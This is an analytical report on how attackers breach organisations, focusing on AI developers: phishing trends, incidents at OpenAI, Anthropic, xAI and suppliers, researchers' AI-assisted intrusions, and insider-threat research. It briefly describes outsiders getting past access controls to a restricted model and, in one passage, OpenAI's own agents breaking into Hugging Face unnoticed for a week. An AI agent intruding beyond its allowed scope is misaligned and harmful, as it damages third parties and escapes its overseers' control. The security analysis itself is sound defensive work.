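Mandiant's figures suggest a rapid shift from email to the phone. Email phishing fell from 22% of its cases in 2022 to 17% in 2023, 14% in 2024 and 6% in 2025. Voice phishing reached 11% in 2025 and became the second most common way in, after software flaws. Mandiant refined its categories for the 2025 figures to separate live conversation from messages, so comparisons with earlier years are less certain.

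Verizon's figures support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Phishing accounted for 16%, the same as in the previous year. Verizon added pretexting, a deception in which the attacker interacts with the victim, to its list of ways in this year because several prominent ransomware attacks had begun that way, though pretexting's overall share had hardly changed. Pretexting often happens by phone but also by email and text message, so its 6% share includes more than calls. Email remains the main channel in Verizon's data, but 41% of social engineering breaches involved another channel, alone or alongside email.

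Voice phishing is more common when the target is a cloud service. SecurityWeek reports that intruders got in through voice phishing in 23% of the cloud intrusions that Mandiant investigated, compared with 15% for email phishing and 6% for software flaws. Email, chat, HR and sales tools are mostly cloud services now, and a login is more useful than a software flaw to an intruder who wants to get into them. Suppliers also do most of the patching, so customers have fewer flaws on their side.

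Two criminal groups, ShinyHunters and Scattered Spider, account for much of that 23%. One group making many successful calls can change a company's yearly figure by several points. The rise of voice phishing may therefore reflect a few skilled callers as much as a general change in how attackers work, and arrests could partly reverse it.

A caller can be more persuasive than an email because the caller can answer objections. Verizon found a median success rate of 1.4% for simulated attacks by email and about 2% for those by phone and text message. It had data on 8,395 email campaigns but only 35 phone and text campaigns, so the difference may be due to who happened to run them. The difference is also far smaller than the one between the most and least successful email lures in the San Diego hospital trial.

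According to ASIS International's *Average Cost Of A Data Breach Hits Six Million Dollars*, IBM's 2026 study of 602 breached organisations attributes 17% of the attacks to voice and text message phishing and another 13% to social engineering such as impersonating help desk staff.

Incident counts do not yet show that AI-written messages are helping more attackers get in. Verizon examined data from Anthropic on 793 users whom the company had acted against for malicious hacking between March 2025 and February 2026. Phishing made up 44% of the techniques these users sought help with for gaining access. Yet phishing's share of breaches has barely changed in several years, and Verizon suggests that AI may be improving attackers' language without raising their success rate. Mandiant likewise does not regard 2025 as the year AI directly caused breaches.

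Unit 42, by contrast, says that AI-written lures are converting more victims. Its report gives no measured conversion rates to support this, and phishing's share of intrusions in its own data was 23% in the year to May 2025 and 22% in 2025. The number of successful phishing attacks could still have risen if other kinds of intrusion rose equally fast.

### Whom attackers target

None of these counts breaks down the deceived employees by job. The nearest figure comes from Unit 42's 2025 report, which found that 66% of social engineering attacks targeted privileged accounts, 45% involved impersonating someone inside the company, and 23% involved a voice call or a request to call back. Palo Alto Networks' *Social Engineering on the Rise* puts the full caseload, which includes other kinds of attack, at more than 700, and the 66% describes roughly 170 of those cases.

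This figure describes the accounts targeted, not the people deceived, so it does not necessarily contradict the idea that attackers prefer low-level office staff. When a caller persuades a help desk agent to reset an administrator's login, the target is a privileged account, but the person deceived is the agent. The same case could support claims that attackers go after engineers and that they go after support staff.

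"Privileged" is also a loose label. Unit 42 found that 99% of the more than 680,000 cloud users, roles and services it analysed had more permissions than they needed, so many accounts in ordinary jobs may count as privileged. The 66% figure is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all accounts is privileged. If one account in ten were privileged, it would mean that attackers strongly prefer such accounts, but if two in three were, it would show no preference.

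Verizon analysed offers by access brokers, criminals who break into companies and sell the access to others. An ordinary user's account typically cost about $700 and an administrator's about $1,300, although the most expensive administrator accounts sold for far more. Buyers evidently consider an ordinary account a useful start. These prices come mainly from criminals who want to deploy ransomware at almost any company. Someone who wanted one developer's weights would care much more about whose account it was.

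Company size and industry also affect how attackers get in. Among the largest companies in Unit 42's 2025 cases, attackers got in through software flaws in 26% of intrusions and through phishing in 17%, compared with 22% each across all cases. Unit 42 suggests that large companies have better email filters and login controls but also more old and unpatched systems. A frontier developer with thousands of employees may not fit this pattern, because it has grown quickly and owns few decades-old systems. Technology companies accounted for 17% of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, more than any other industry.

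### What the counts leave out

Deception can account for a larger share of intrusions without becoming a greater risk. Suppose a company suffers 100 intrusions, of which 32 begin with software flaws and 17 with deception, as in Mandiant's figures. If faster patching prevents half of the 32, the company suffers only 84 intrusions, and deception's share rises from 17% to 20%, even though employees are no easier to deceive and are attacked no more often.

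Tony Martin-Vegue, a risk analyst who wrote an appendix to Verizon's report, similarly notes that ransomware's presence in 48% of breaches does not mean a company has a 48% chance of suffering it. A breach enters the data only if the attack succeeded, somebody noticed, the record had enough detail and a contributor passed it on. Verizon excludes "unknown" causes from its percentages, and Mandiant counts only the investigations in which it identified how the attackers got in. If phone calls leave fewer traces than malware, both companies will undercount attacks made by phone.

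Verizon's most quoted figure on this subject is that the "human element" played a part in 62% of breaches. That covers any unintended contribution by a person, such as a mistaken setting or a file sent to the wrong address. Deception and pressure appeared in only 21% of breaches, so at least 41 of the 62 percentage points come from something else. An engineer who leaves a database open counts the same as a clerk who answers a fraudulent call.

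All of the publishers have something to sell. Mandiant and Unit 42 count cases from clients who hired them, mostly large organisations in serious trouble, and Unit 42 says its clients called because the situation had escalated. Unit 42 also reports that identity weaknesses contributed to nearly 90% of its investigations. Its parent company sells identity security products, and Unit 42 advises readers, among other things, to take out a retainer for incident response. The data are still worth using, because the companies that handle intrusions know more about them than anyone else, but their commercial interest is a reason to read their definitions closely.

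Verizon pools data from many sellers to reduce the influence of any one, but a single seller can still strongly influence its smaller samples. Keepnet, which sells phishing simulations, contributed data on voice and text message phishing to the 2026 edition. Help Net Security's *Keepnet contributes voice and SMS phishing data to the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) concludes that testing staff only by email leaves major channels untested. That is true of companies whose staff use phones heavily, but the conclusion also gives companies a reason to buy Keepnet's product.

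The most serious gap in the evidence on office staff is that no count includes failed attempts, which researchers would need to estimate how susceptible staff are. At Twitter, several people recognised the calls and reported them, but the public remembers that staff were fooled. Nobody knows how many callers Clorox's help desk turned away before August 2023, or how many finance employees have hung up on a fake executive. An agent who handles 10,000 reset requests in a year, 20 of them fraudulent, and approves one of those 20 has stopped 95% of the frauds but may still have caused the worst breach in the company's history.

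Incident counts are also skewed towards intruders who announce themselves. Ransomware gangs demand money and publish their victims' names, while spies try to stay unnoticed. Verizon acknowledges that it may overrepresent ransomware gangs because so much data about them is available. Financial gain was a motive in 86% of its social engineering breaches and espionage in 25%, with some breaches counted under both. State agencies seeking model weights, the attackers RAND worries about most, are among the intruders whose successes are least likely to appear in any yearly report. The RSA breach is one of the few cases in which the public learned in detail how such an attack went from an ordinary employee to a company's central secret.

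## Incidents at AI developers

The yearly counts combine technology firms with casinos, retailers and factories, and none lists AI developers separately. The record of incidents at these developers is short, starting in 2023, and most incidents involve messages, customer lists or source code rather than model weights. But nearly every case has a public account of how the intruder got in, what they reached and where the intrusion stopped.

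### 2023 to 2025

In early 2023, an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging and read a forum where employees discussed the company's technology. The intruder stole details about the design of OpenAI's AI systems but did not get into the systems where the company builds and houses them, Jackson reported in *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (2024). OpenAI has never explained publicly how the intruder got in, so the case is not evidence for or against non-technical staff being the weak point.

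According to ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* (2024), the intruder apparently got no training data, algorithms or results. The loss may still have been serious, since employees' chat can reveal training methods. If the whole company could read the breached forum, a recruiter's login would have given an intruder the same access to it as a researcher's.

Later in 2023, the security company Wiz found that AI researchers at Microsoft had exposed 38 terabytes of internal storage. They had meant to share some training data with the public, but the link they published gave access to the whole store. It held backups of two employees' computers, with passwords, secret keys and more than 30,000 internal chat messages. Technical staff made this mistake during technical work, without being deceived by an attacker.

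In January 2024, Anthropic told some of its customers that a contractor had accidentally sent a third party a file listing customers' names and what they owed at the end of 2023. Anthropic called this an isolated human error and said that nobody had broken into its systems. Only the information in the file was exposed. Finance departments routinely handle such files, and anyone with access to one can send it to the wrong address.

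The clearest attempt to deceive a developer's staff was a phishing campaign that the email security company Proofpoint described in May 2024. It targeted fewer than ten people, all apparently connected to one leading American AI organisation that Proofpoint did not name. The sender claimed to have had trouble with an AI tool and asked the recipient to answer some questions or pass them on to technical staff. The attached file installed software that gives an attacker control of the computer.

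In October 2024, OpenAI described what may have been the same campaign. A group called SweetSpecter, which OpenAI suspects is based in China, had posed as a ChatGPT user asking for help and sent malicious files to employees' work and personal email addresses. OpenAI's filters stopped the messages to work addresses before they reached an inbox, but would not have covered the personal ones. OpenAI also closed ChatGPT accounts that the group had used for research and help with code.

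SweetSpecter disguised its messages as customer support requests, but in the campaign that Proofpoint saw, it sent them to AI experts. The same messages would have been harder for support agents to refuse, because they have to deal with such requests, while an engineer can ignore or forward them. The group's choice of experts suggests that it cared more about its targets' access than about how easy they were to deceive.

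In spring 2025, an engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, mistakenly exposed a private key in code on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share their work. For about two months, anyone who found the key could have queried at least 60 private models, including unreleased versions of xAI's Grok, the security journalist Brian Krebs reported. A company that scans GitHub for leaked keys warned the engineer at the start of March, but the key still worked at the end of April. Anyone who used it would have had the kind of access that an intruder gets by hijacking an office account with an in-house assistant.

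In November 2025, attackers deceived someone at Mixpanel, an analytics supplier that measured how people used the website where programmers manage their OpenAI accounts. Mixpanel traced the breach to a text-message phishing campaign. The intruder copied a dataset that included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers of OpenAI's business customers. The dataset held no chats, passwords, keys or payment details, because OpenAI had not sent Mixpanel any. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned the affected customers to expect phishing messages using the stolen details.

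### Spring 2026: contractors and developer tools

Anthropic accidentally exposed internal material twice within a week in late March 2026. A journalist and security researchers found that the system behind its blog, which held marketing material, had left close to 3,000 unpublished files open to anyone. They included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos, a model the public did not yet know about. A few days later, a mistake in the engineers' release process published the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The company attributed both incidents to human error, and neither exposed model weights.

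In the same weeks, attackers were hiding malicious code in the free software that programmers build on. Victims of this kind of attack, called a supply-chain compromise, install the code as part of a tool they already trust. Mercor, a training-data firm that hires experts to write and grade material for AI developers, said it was breached through a malicious version of LiteLLM, a tool that connects software to language models. Mercor works for several frontier developers, so its files held information about their projects. Meta paused its work with the firm.

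Facts from the Mercor leak soon helped outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026 and offered only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Bloomberg reported that members of a private online group started using it on the day of the announcement. One member worked for a contractor and had permission to use Anthropic's models for evaluation work. The group combined that access with leaked details of how Anthropic arranges its models, and worked out where the new one was.

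The group said it wanted to try the model and had avoided using it for hacking. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's environment. Nobody obtained any weights, either in this case or when other contractors used the company's models without permission that spring.

The check on which models a given login may use apparently failed. A contractor allowed to evaluate some models should get an error when requesting another, even after correctly guessing its location. The contractor was a willing insider, so nobody had to be deceived. The group got no weights, but its access defeated the purpose of restricting the model.

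Two supply-chain compromises affected OpenAI. The first, on 31 March, involved a code library called Axios. An automated process that OpenAI uses to sign its Mac applications downloaded a malicious version of the library. Computers use the signing certificate to recognise a program as genuine, so an attacker who stole it could make a malicious program look like ChatGPT. OpenAI concluded that the attackers had probably not obtained the certificate, but replaced it anyway.

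Google attributed the Axios attack to a North Korean group, which began by deceiving the library's lead maintainer. The attackers posed as the founder of a real company, invited the maintainer to a convincing workspace and then a video call, and got the maintainer to install a supposed update. The maintainer was an experienced programmer, but many companies would have called this approach a typical attack on a recruiter, because it relied on a plausible stranger and a meeting that the attackers had set up.

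The second compromise came in May through a set of packages called TanStack, and went further than the first. The malicious code ran on two OpenAI employees' devices and stole credentials that gave access to a limited number of internal source code repositories, according to Daily Security Review's *OpenAI Confirms Breach via Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack*. The wider campaign collected keys that engineers keep on their machines, including those for cloud accounts and code repositories. Recruiters would rarely have such keys on their laptops or install such a package.

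*Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (OpenAI) reports that the attack affected the signing keys for OpenAI's Windows, Mac, iPhone and Android applications. OpenAI replaced the keys and gave Mac users until 12 June to update. The attack did not affect customers' passwords or the API keys their software uses to access OpenAI's models. OpenAI also warned people not to install its applications from links in emails, messages or advertisements. As with the Mixpanel breach, an attack on technical staff had given criminals a more convincing pretext for deceiving other people.

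### Hacktron and OpenAI, July 2026

On 23 July 2026, researchers Harsh Jaiswal, Mohan Pedhapati and Rahul Maini of the small security company Hacktron began testing OpenAI's public help forum. Two days later they controlled several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. They published the details that September in *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026), using their online names.

The researchers combined two flaws and did not need to deceive anyone. The first was in Discourse, the third-party discussion software the forum runs on, where a component that processed uploaded images let an outsider run commands on the forum's server. The second, in OpenAI's own sign-on system, let the researchers go from someone's forum session to the same person's accounts for ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming agent (The Express Tribune, *Anthropic's Claude helped cybersecurity researchers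 breach OpenAI*, 2026).

People can connect these accounts to other services, so the researchers might also have been able to reach GitHub, Slack and Outlook email. To prove their access without reading confidential material, they had an employee's Codex propose a harmless change in the private repository that holds OpenAI's core source code. They then stopped and updated their report to OpenAI. The company paid them $6,500, according to the Wall Street Journal, which first reported the incident.

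Companies normally have a second person review a proposed change before it becomes part of the code, and Hacktron did not test whether a malicious one would have passed review. An intruder who only wanted to copy code or learn methods would not have needed a proposal to pass. The researchers' proposal was number 1,186,742 in the repository, so one more would hardly have stood out by its presence alone.

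Commentators interpreted the case differently. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) presented it as a sign of how vulnerable frontier developers are, and most headlines stressed that the researchers had used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, argues that Claude helped write the code that exploited the image flaw, but people chose the target and found the way through OpenAI's sign-on. Trent attributes the breach to failures in patching and identity management that a competent security team should have prevented.

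That criticism is more convincing for the sign-on system than for the forum. A fix for the image component already existed, but nobody had treated it as a security fix, so the version of Linux the forum ran on had not adopted it. A company that installed every security update would still have missed it. The sign-on flaw was in a system OpenAI controlled, and it let a problem on a public message board lead to access to employees' work accounts.

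Three people working for about three days is probably less effort than a system at RAND's SL2 should withstand. However, RAND's levels apply to the systems that protect weights, and Hacktron did not test those systems.

The office staff at risk were those whose job or habits made them active in the forum, where a company's people talk to its customers. Attackers could take over their accounts however carefully they treated messages. A security key would probably not have protected them either, because it guards the moment of signing in and the researchers carried over a session that already existed.

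An intruder's further access depended on which services each employee had connected to their assistant. An assistant linked to email, chat and code works like a second single sign-on. A support agent who had connected only Outlook and Slack would have exposed correspondence, while the employee whose Codex was linked to GitHub exposed the code.

### Cathedral and Anthropic, October 2026

On 26 October 2026, the Washington Post reported that Cathedral, a security start-up only months old, had used AI agents to get into Anthropic's internal systems. The agents found a way into sales, HR and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, 2026). Like Hacktron, Cathedral used software flaws, in its case in business software that Anthropic had bought from other companies.

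Cathedral's AI agents reached Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages, according to *Agentes de IA de la startup Cathedral acceden a los sistemas internos* (2026), a summary of the Post's story by the Peruvian outlet Crónica Viva. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had seen a limited set of internal information from its sales, HR and IT systems. It said that its source code, model weights and users' conversations with Claude were safe, and that Cathedral had exaggerated what the findings meant for national security.

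The two companies also give different accounts of how long the attack took. Cathedral says its agents needed less than 12 hours. Anthropic says the start-up spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, gave up and then attacked a supplier's product (Tangermann, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, 2026). Both can be true if Cathedral counted only the attempt that worked. If Anthropic's account is right, its own software held up better than the supplier's, as one would expect of a company that puts most of its security effort into its models.

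Both companies have reasons to slant their accounts. Cathedral sells security to at least three US federal agencies and investors have valued it at $1.4 billion, so a spectacular result helps its business. Anthropic had filed to sell shares to the public that same month and had a strong reason to play the incident down. Their accounts are therefore most reliable where they agree, on which systems and what kinds of data were involved.

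Anthropic said that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off the access the same day. It has no evidence that anyone else used the same flaws. Cutting off an intruder within a day would be soon enough in the median intrusion that Unit 42 handled in 2025, but far too late in the fastest quarter of intrusions. A real thief would have had no reason to report the activity, and it is unclear from Anthropic's statement how much of it the company would have noticed without a report.

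The agents did not reach the weights, but that is weak evidence that a determined intruder could not have. Cathedral had access only briefly before Anthropic ended it. Cathedral showed that its agents could get into the office systems, but nobody tested the steps from there to a model.

The information the agents saw would still have been useful for those steps. Office chat can contain names and passwords, and the salaries and job offers would help a foreign intelligence service choose employees to offer money to, or write a convincing message about someone's pay. Anthropic did not specify which IT systems the agents reached, but if these included the tickets in which employees ask for new logins or devices, an intruder could also have learned what a normal help desk request looks like.

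An unnamed Trump administration official told the Post that if a group of young people with a new company could do this, China was probably not far behind. That is a reasonable judgement about business systems, since a state has more people and time than Cathedral, but it does not show that China could reach the weights, which sit behind controls that Cathedral did not get past. Alex Stamos, who runs security at the AI coding start-up Cognition, said that connecting other firms' applications to corporate systems is already a huge problem for everyone.

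Departments such as sales and HR often choose those applications themselves, so non-technical staff can increase a company's exposure by buying and connecting a tool, even if no one deceives them. It is not publicly known whether this happened at Anthropic.

In another October case, police arrested a Saudi national accused of bugging a San Francisco conference room used by OpenAI's executives. If the accusation is true, the bugging relied on physical access rather than software, and keeping strangers out of meeting rooms is mostly a job for reception and office staff.

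### The cases by way in

The table sorts the incidents by what first gave access. It leaves out the conference room incident, since little about it has been proved, and groups together Anthropic's two mistakes of March 2026.

| Way in | Incident | What it reached | Where it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceived person | SweetSpecter's emails to OpenAI staff, 2024 | Nothing, as far as is known | Email filters, at the work addresses |
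| Deceived person | Mixpanel, 2025 | Contact details of OpenAI's business customers | The data that Mixpanel held |
| Deceived person, then developer tool | Axios library, 2026 | OpenAI's process for signing Mac applications | Probably short of the certificate |
| Contractor access | File sent by an Anthropic contractor, 2024 | Customers' names and balances | The one file |
| Contractor access | Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Use of a restricted model | The contractor's environment |
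| Developer tool | Mercor, 2026 | Information about developers' projects | Mercor's own systems, but the leak helped the Mythos Preview group |
| Developer tool | TanStack packages, 2026 | Some of OpenAI's source code and its signing keys | Two devices and a few repositories |
| Software flaw | Hacktron, 2026 | OpenAI employees' accounts and the main code repository | The researchers stopped |
| Software flaw | Cathedral, 2026 | Anthropic's sales, HR and IT systems | Anthropic cut off access |
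| Staff mistake | Microsoft, 2023 | Two employees' backups, with passwords and chat | Microsoft withdrew the link after a warning |
| Staff mistake | xAI key, 2025 | Use of about 60 private models | xAI acted after a second warning |
| Staff mistake | Anthropic's blog files and Claude Code, 2026 | Draft announcements and source code | Neither exposed weights |
| Unknown | OpenAI's messaging, 2023 | Discussions of AI designs | Short of the systems that hold the models |

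Seven of these incidents are successful intrusions with a known way in: Mixpanel, Mythos Preview, Mercor, the Axios library, TanStack, Hacktron and Cathedral. None began with someone deceiving a developer's own recruiter, accountant, support agent or help desk. Two did begin with deception, but one victim worked for an analytics supplier and the other maintained a free code library. Two in seven is in line with the sixth to a third that the yearly counts suggest.

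All seven incidents began with something that another organisation wrote, ran or staffed. Hacktron also needed a flaw in OpenAI's own sign-on system, but started with forum software from another company. Perfect training for the developers' office staff would have prevented none of these incidents.

When an incident depended on one person's device or account, technical staff were the more useful way in. The two devices in the TanStack case led to source code, and the xAI employee's key gave direct access to unreleased models. Incidents involving office work, such as the billing file and the blog drafts, exposed information but no account that could be used to gain further access. Cathedral's case is a partial exception, because the office systems held enough to prepare a second attack.

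Sorting the cases by their first step also hides that one case can have several causes. The Mythos Preview case needed both a willing contractor and a leak at Mercor, which came from a poisoned tool. It could therefore also be classed under developer tools, and defenders could have prevented it by addressing either the leak or the contractor. A better check on which models the contractor could open would have stopped it whatever had leaked.

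### What undisclosed cases could change

Seven intrusions are too few to rule out much. If a sixth of successful intrusions at AI developers began with someone deceiving one of the developer's own employees, a set of seven would still include no such case about 28% of the time ((5/6)⁷ ≈ 0.28). If the share were a third, this would happen about 6% of the time. The public record therefore makes it unlikely that most intrusions at developers start this way, but it is consistent with a share similar to that at other companies.

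The calculation wrongly assumes that the public cases are a random sample. Two of the seven are known because researchers wanted to publish them, but researchers rarely test whether employees can be deceived, because companies that pay for reports of flaws usually forbid it. Attacks through poisoned code libraries hit many companies at once, so they become public whether or not any one victim wants them to. Companies usually have to tell customers about breaches of their data. If an intruder deceived a recruiter, read internal chat for a month and took no customer data, the intrusion would not become public in any of these ways.

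OpenAI told neither the public nor the FBI about a 2023 intrusion because it believed the intruder had taken no user or partner data and was probably a private individual with no ties to a foreign power, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI messaging system hacked* (2024). The public learned of it more than a year later because people inside the company talked to a newspaper. A company that applied the same test could keep quiet about stolen training methods, or even stolen weights, since neither is customer data.

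Some staff thought the decision too relaxed. After the intrusion, Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at OpenAI, wrote to its board that the company was not doing enough to stop foreign governments, especially China's, from stealing its secrets. OpenAI has since been more open about some incidents. It disclosed the TanStack compromise, for example, though it had little choice because Mac users had to update their applications.

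Other cases stay hidden because the victim does not know about them. In July 2026, OpenAI's own AI agents broke into Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets, though nobody had deceived an employee. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI found out a week later. A developer that can miss an intrusion by its own software for a week could take even longer to notice a patient outsider reading an HR officer's email.

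Three undisclosed cases that began with a deceived recruiter or help desk agent would raise the count from none in seven to three in ten. But undisclosed cases could equally involve an engineer's stolen key or a bribed researcher, and there are no grounds to assume that they all began with non-technical staff. Developers could also help to fill the gap in evidence on failed attempts by publishing how many impostors their help desks turn away.

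## Insider research: bribed, planted and aggrieved staff

Employees who sell customer records, take a job under a false name or delete files in revenge know what they are doing, unlike those deceived by a phone call, and many of the usual controls do little to stop them. A security key, for example, only proves that the account's owner is signing in, which does not help when the owner is the person doing the harm.

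### What the research is built on

Much of the evidence comes from CERT, a security research group at Carnegie Mellon University that has collected cases since 2001. The US Secret Service supplied the first 150 case files, and CERT added more cases and confidential information from victim organisations, prosecutors and convicted insiders. The collection now holds more than 3,000 cases, according to CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk*, and in each a court convicted the insider or found them liable.

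The collection therefore leaves out insiders whom nobody caught and those whose employers dismissed them quietly. It also has no comparison group of honest employees, so CERT can show which jobs convicted fraudsters held, but not how likely an accountant is to become one. Finance and insurance account for 28% of the victim organisations, public administration for 20%, and information technology for only 6.5%. Banks and public agencies employ many clerks who handle money and records, so the collection probably contains more clerks than a sample of AI developers would.

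### Who commits which crime

The most useful breakdown by job comes from the 2009 edition of CERT's guide, which analysed 190 American cases, nearly all from 1996 to 2007. The table covers the three main types of crime, with a few cases counted under two types. Seventeen other cases had different motives.

| | Theft or alteration of data for money | Theft for business advantage | Sabotage of IT systems |
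|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 77 | 24 | 80 |
| Typical job | Low-level and non-technical, such as data entry or customer service | Technical (71%) or sales (29%) | Technical, such as system administrator |
| Still employed at the time | 72 of 77 | 75% | A minority |
| Access used | Mostly their own | Mostly their own | Mostly access they no longer had or never had |
| Recruited by an outsider | Half of thefts, under a third of alterations | Under a quarter | None |

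Non-technical staff thus appear mainly in the first column, which consists largely of fraud cases. An earlier Carnegie Mellon University presentation (2006) describes the typical fraudster similarly, though many of its 116 cases are probably the same ones. In CRN's *CERT: Insider Threats Can Have Costly Security Consequences*, Dawn Cappelli, then at CERT, gave help desk workers and bank tellers as examples of support staff who conspire with outsiders.

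These frauds needed little skill, and about a third lasted more than a year. Network monitoring exposed only one of the 77. A payroll manager took more than $300,000 by adding her husband to the payroll each week and removing him once his pay cheque had been issued. An accountant noticed about a year after she left. The U.S. Secret Service and CERT/SEI's *Insider Threat Study* (2008) describes a customer service agent at a government agency who used a sick supervisor's password to cut people's bills in return for fees. After being promoted and losing access to the billing computers, the agent enlisted a former colleague to carry on.

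Theft for business advantage is the closest match to stealing a developer's weights or training methods. In the 24 cases of this kind, 71% of the thieves were technical staff (scientists, programmers or engineers), though with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about half to 85%. None of the thieves used administrator access to steal. They mostly took information that their jobs let them open, and nearly 80% had already accepted another job or started a competing company. The seven salespeople are a reminder that a company's secrets include its customers and prices as well as its code.

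The collection has less information on state espionage, and CERT's 2012 and 2018 analyses leave out espionage cases. But in a quarter of the 24 thefts for business advantage, the information went to a foreign company or government organisation.

### How someone becomes an insider threat

*Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks* (Shaw and Sellers, 2015) sets out the best-known account of how insiders turn hostile, the critical path, which is based on past cases. Each of its four steps raises the risk that the person will commit a hostile act.

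The path starts with predispositions the person brings to the job. Shaw's *Implications of the Critical Pathway to Insider Risk for Current Personnel Security* lists personality and psychiatric issues, earlier violations and risky social connections. Stress follows, for example from debt, a divorce or a missed promotion. The person then starts to behave in ways colleagues could notice, such as quarrelling, breaking security rules or looking at files unrelated to their work. The last step is a poor response by the organisation, which may ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly or punish it in a way that makes matters worse.

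In a hypothetical case, a payroll officer at an AI developer hid an earlier dismissal when applying. The officer falls into debt, is passed over for promotion and begins opening salary records without a work reason. A manager who dislikes confrontation moves the officer to another team but leaves the old access in place. The company had little control over the hidden dismissal or the debt, but it could have asked about the salary searches and revoked the access. These steps can also happen in a different order, since a clumsy response can itself cause stress.

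CERT's sabotage cases fit this account fairly well. More than half of the saboteurs had seemed disgruntled, and most acted in revenge for events such as a dismissal, a demotion or a disappointing bonus. Managers sometimes missed or ignored the warning signs, and in other cases their sanctions made the behaviour worse.

In *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (2014), the nuclear security researchers Matthew Bunn and Scott Sagan drew ten lessons from cases in which well-guarded organisations had missed an insider. Several apply directly to an office. Leaders assume that serious insiders exist only elsewhere, trust background checks too much, rely on a single safeguard, and expect staff to follow the security rules and someone to recognise warning signs and act on them.

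Nidal Hasan, a US Army psychiatrist, killed 13 people at Fort Hood in 2009. Colleagues had heard him express extremist views, and the FBI had seen his emails to a radical cleric, but his superiors still wrote favourable evaluations. People find reasons not to act on a warning sign because doing so means accusing a colleague. *Seven Science-Based Commandments for Understanding and Countering Insider Threats* likewise attributes most failures to prevent or detect insiders to human behaviour rather than technology.

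### Can anyone predict it?

Both accounts are based on people who had already done harm. Analysts like the critical path because it fits the cases they have worked on, but many employees with debts, grudges and difficult personalities never steal anything. To test whether the model predicts offending, researchers would have to record these factors across a large workforce and then see who offended. CERT acknowledges that dependable data are scarce, partly because the information is so personal.

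In *Identifying At-Risk Employees*, Frank Greitzer and colleagues (2012) asked HR specialists to rate the risk posed by hypothetical employees with different combinations of twelve warning signs, such as anger and absenteeism. They then built a statistical model that largely reproduced the ratings. Such a model could help a company apply its HR officers' judgement consistently, but matching their ratings does not show that the judgement is right.

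Many records also lack the warning signs. In CERT's latest guide, the most common concerning behaviour is going to work for a competitor, which appears in 89 incidents, while disgruntlement appears in 57. Measured against the 1,314 incidents that the guide sorts by type, even the most common sign would be on record for only about 7%. CERT's closer study of sabotage found far more disgruntlement, which suggests that court files may omit behaviour the prosecutor did not need.

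Even a very good monitoring system would produce mostly false alarms, because malicious insiders are rare. Suppose that five of a developer's 5,000 employees will steal something this year, and that the system flags 90% of thieves and 5% of everyone else. These figures are invented and favour the system.

| | Thieves | Honest employees | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |
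| Flagged | 4.5 | about 250 | about 254 |

Only about one flagged employee in 57 is a thief. For half of those flagged to be thieves, the system would have to wrongly flag fewer than one honest employee in 1,100. False alarms also do harm, because an employee who learns of an unfounded investigation has a new grievance, and the company has made the kind of poor response that Shaw and Sellers warn about.

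Checking only the employees who are leaving works better. In CERT's cases of theft for business advantage, almost 70% of the thefts took place within three weeks of the thief's resignation. If 500 employees leave in the year and the five thieves follow that pattern, about 3.5 of the thieves will be among the leavers. The same system would flag about 28 leavers, three of them thieves, or one in nine. A security team can review the downloads of 28 people without treating the whole workforce as suspects. This check would still miss a thief who started stealing long before resigning.

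### Bribed: Coinbase's support agents

In 2009 CERT described a recurring pattern in which an outsider recruits someone in a low-paid, non-technical job who can see customer records, pays them for copies and uses the copies for fraud. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed a case that matched it closely.

Criminals paid support agents outside the United States to copy customer data from Coinbase's internal tools. The agents worked for the company or its contractors and needed access to the records to help customers. In the months before 11 May, Coinbase's monitoring caught some of them viewing records without a business reason, and the company dismissed them and warned the customers it thought were affected. On 11 May it received an email from someone who claimed to have the data and demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused to pay and offered the same sum as a reward for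 information leading to arrests.

Coinbase told the attorney general of Maine that data on 69,461 people had been stolen in a breach dating from late December 2024. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents, the last four digits of social security numbers, account balances and transaction histories. The agents had no access to passwords or private keys and could not move customers' money, so the criminals used the data to pose as Coinbase and persuade customers to hand over their cryptocurrency. Coinbase estimated the cost at $180 million to $400 million, including repayments to customers.

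Reuters reported in June 2025 that part of the Coinbase leak came from an office in India run by the outsourcing company TaskUs, where a worker had been caught photographing her screen with her own phone. Former employees said TaskUs then dismissed more than 200 people. TaskUs said it had dismissed two for stealing data and believed they had been recruited by a wider criminal campaign that also affected Coinbase's other suppliers.

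Training would not have helped, because the agents understood what they were doing. Blocking file transfers does not stop an agent from photographing the screen. More useful controls hide details that agents don't need and limit how many records they can open, for example by showing a customer's record only when that customer has an open ticket. Coinbase had restricted what its agents could do, so the bribes bought information rather than control of accounts, but customers still lost a great deal of money.

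The CERT Insider Threat Center (2012) advises companies to treat outsourced providers as insiders when assessing risk. The CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) reports an increase in crimes by the staff of business partners. An AI developer that outsources its support has the same exposure as Coinbase. The developer's support agents may be able to see billing details and, depending on the tool, customers' conversations with the model.

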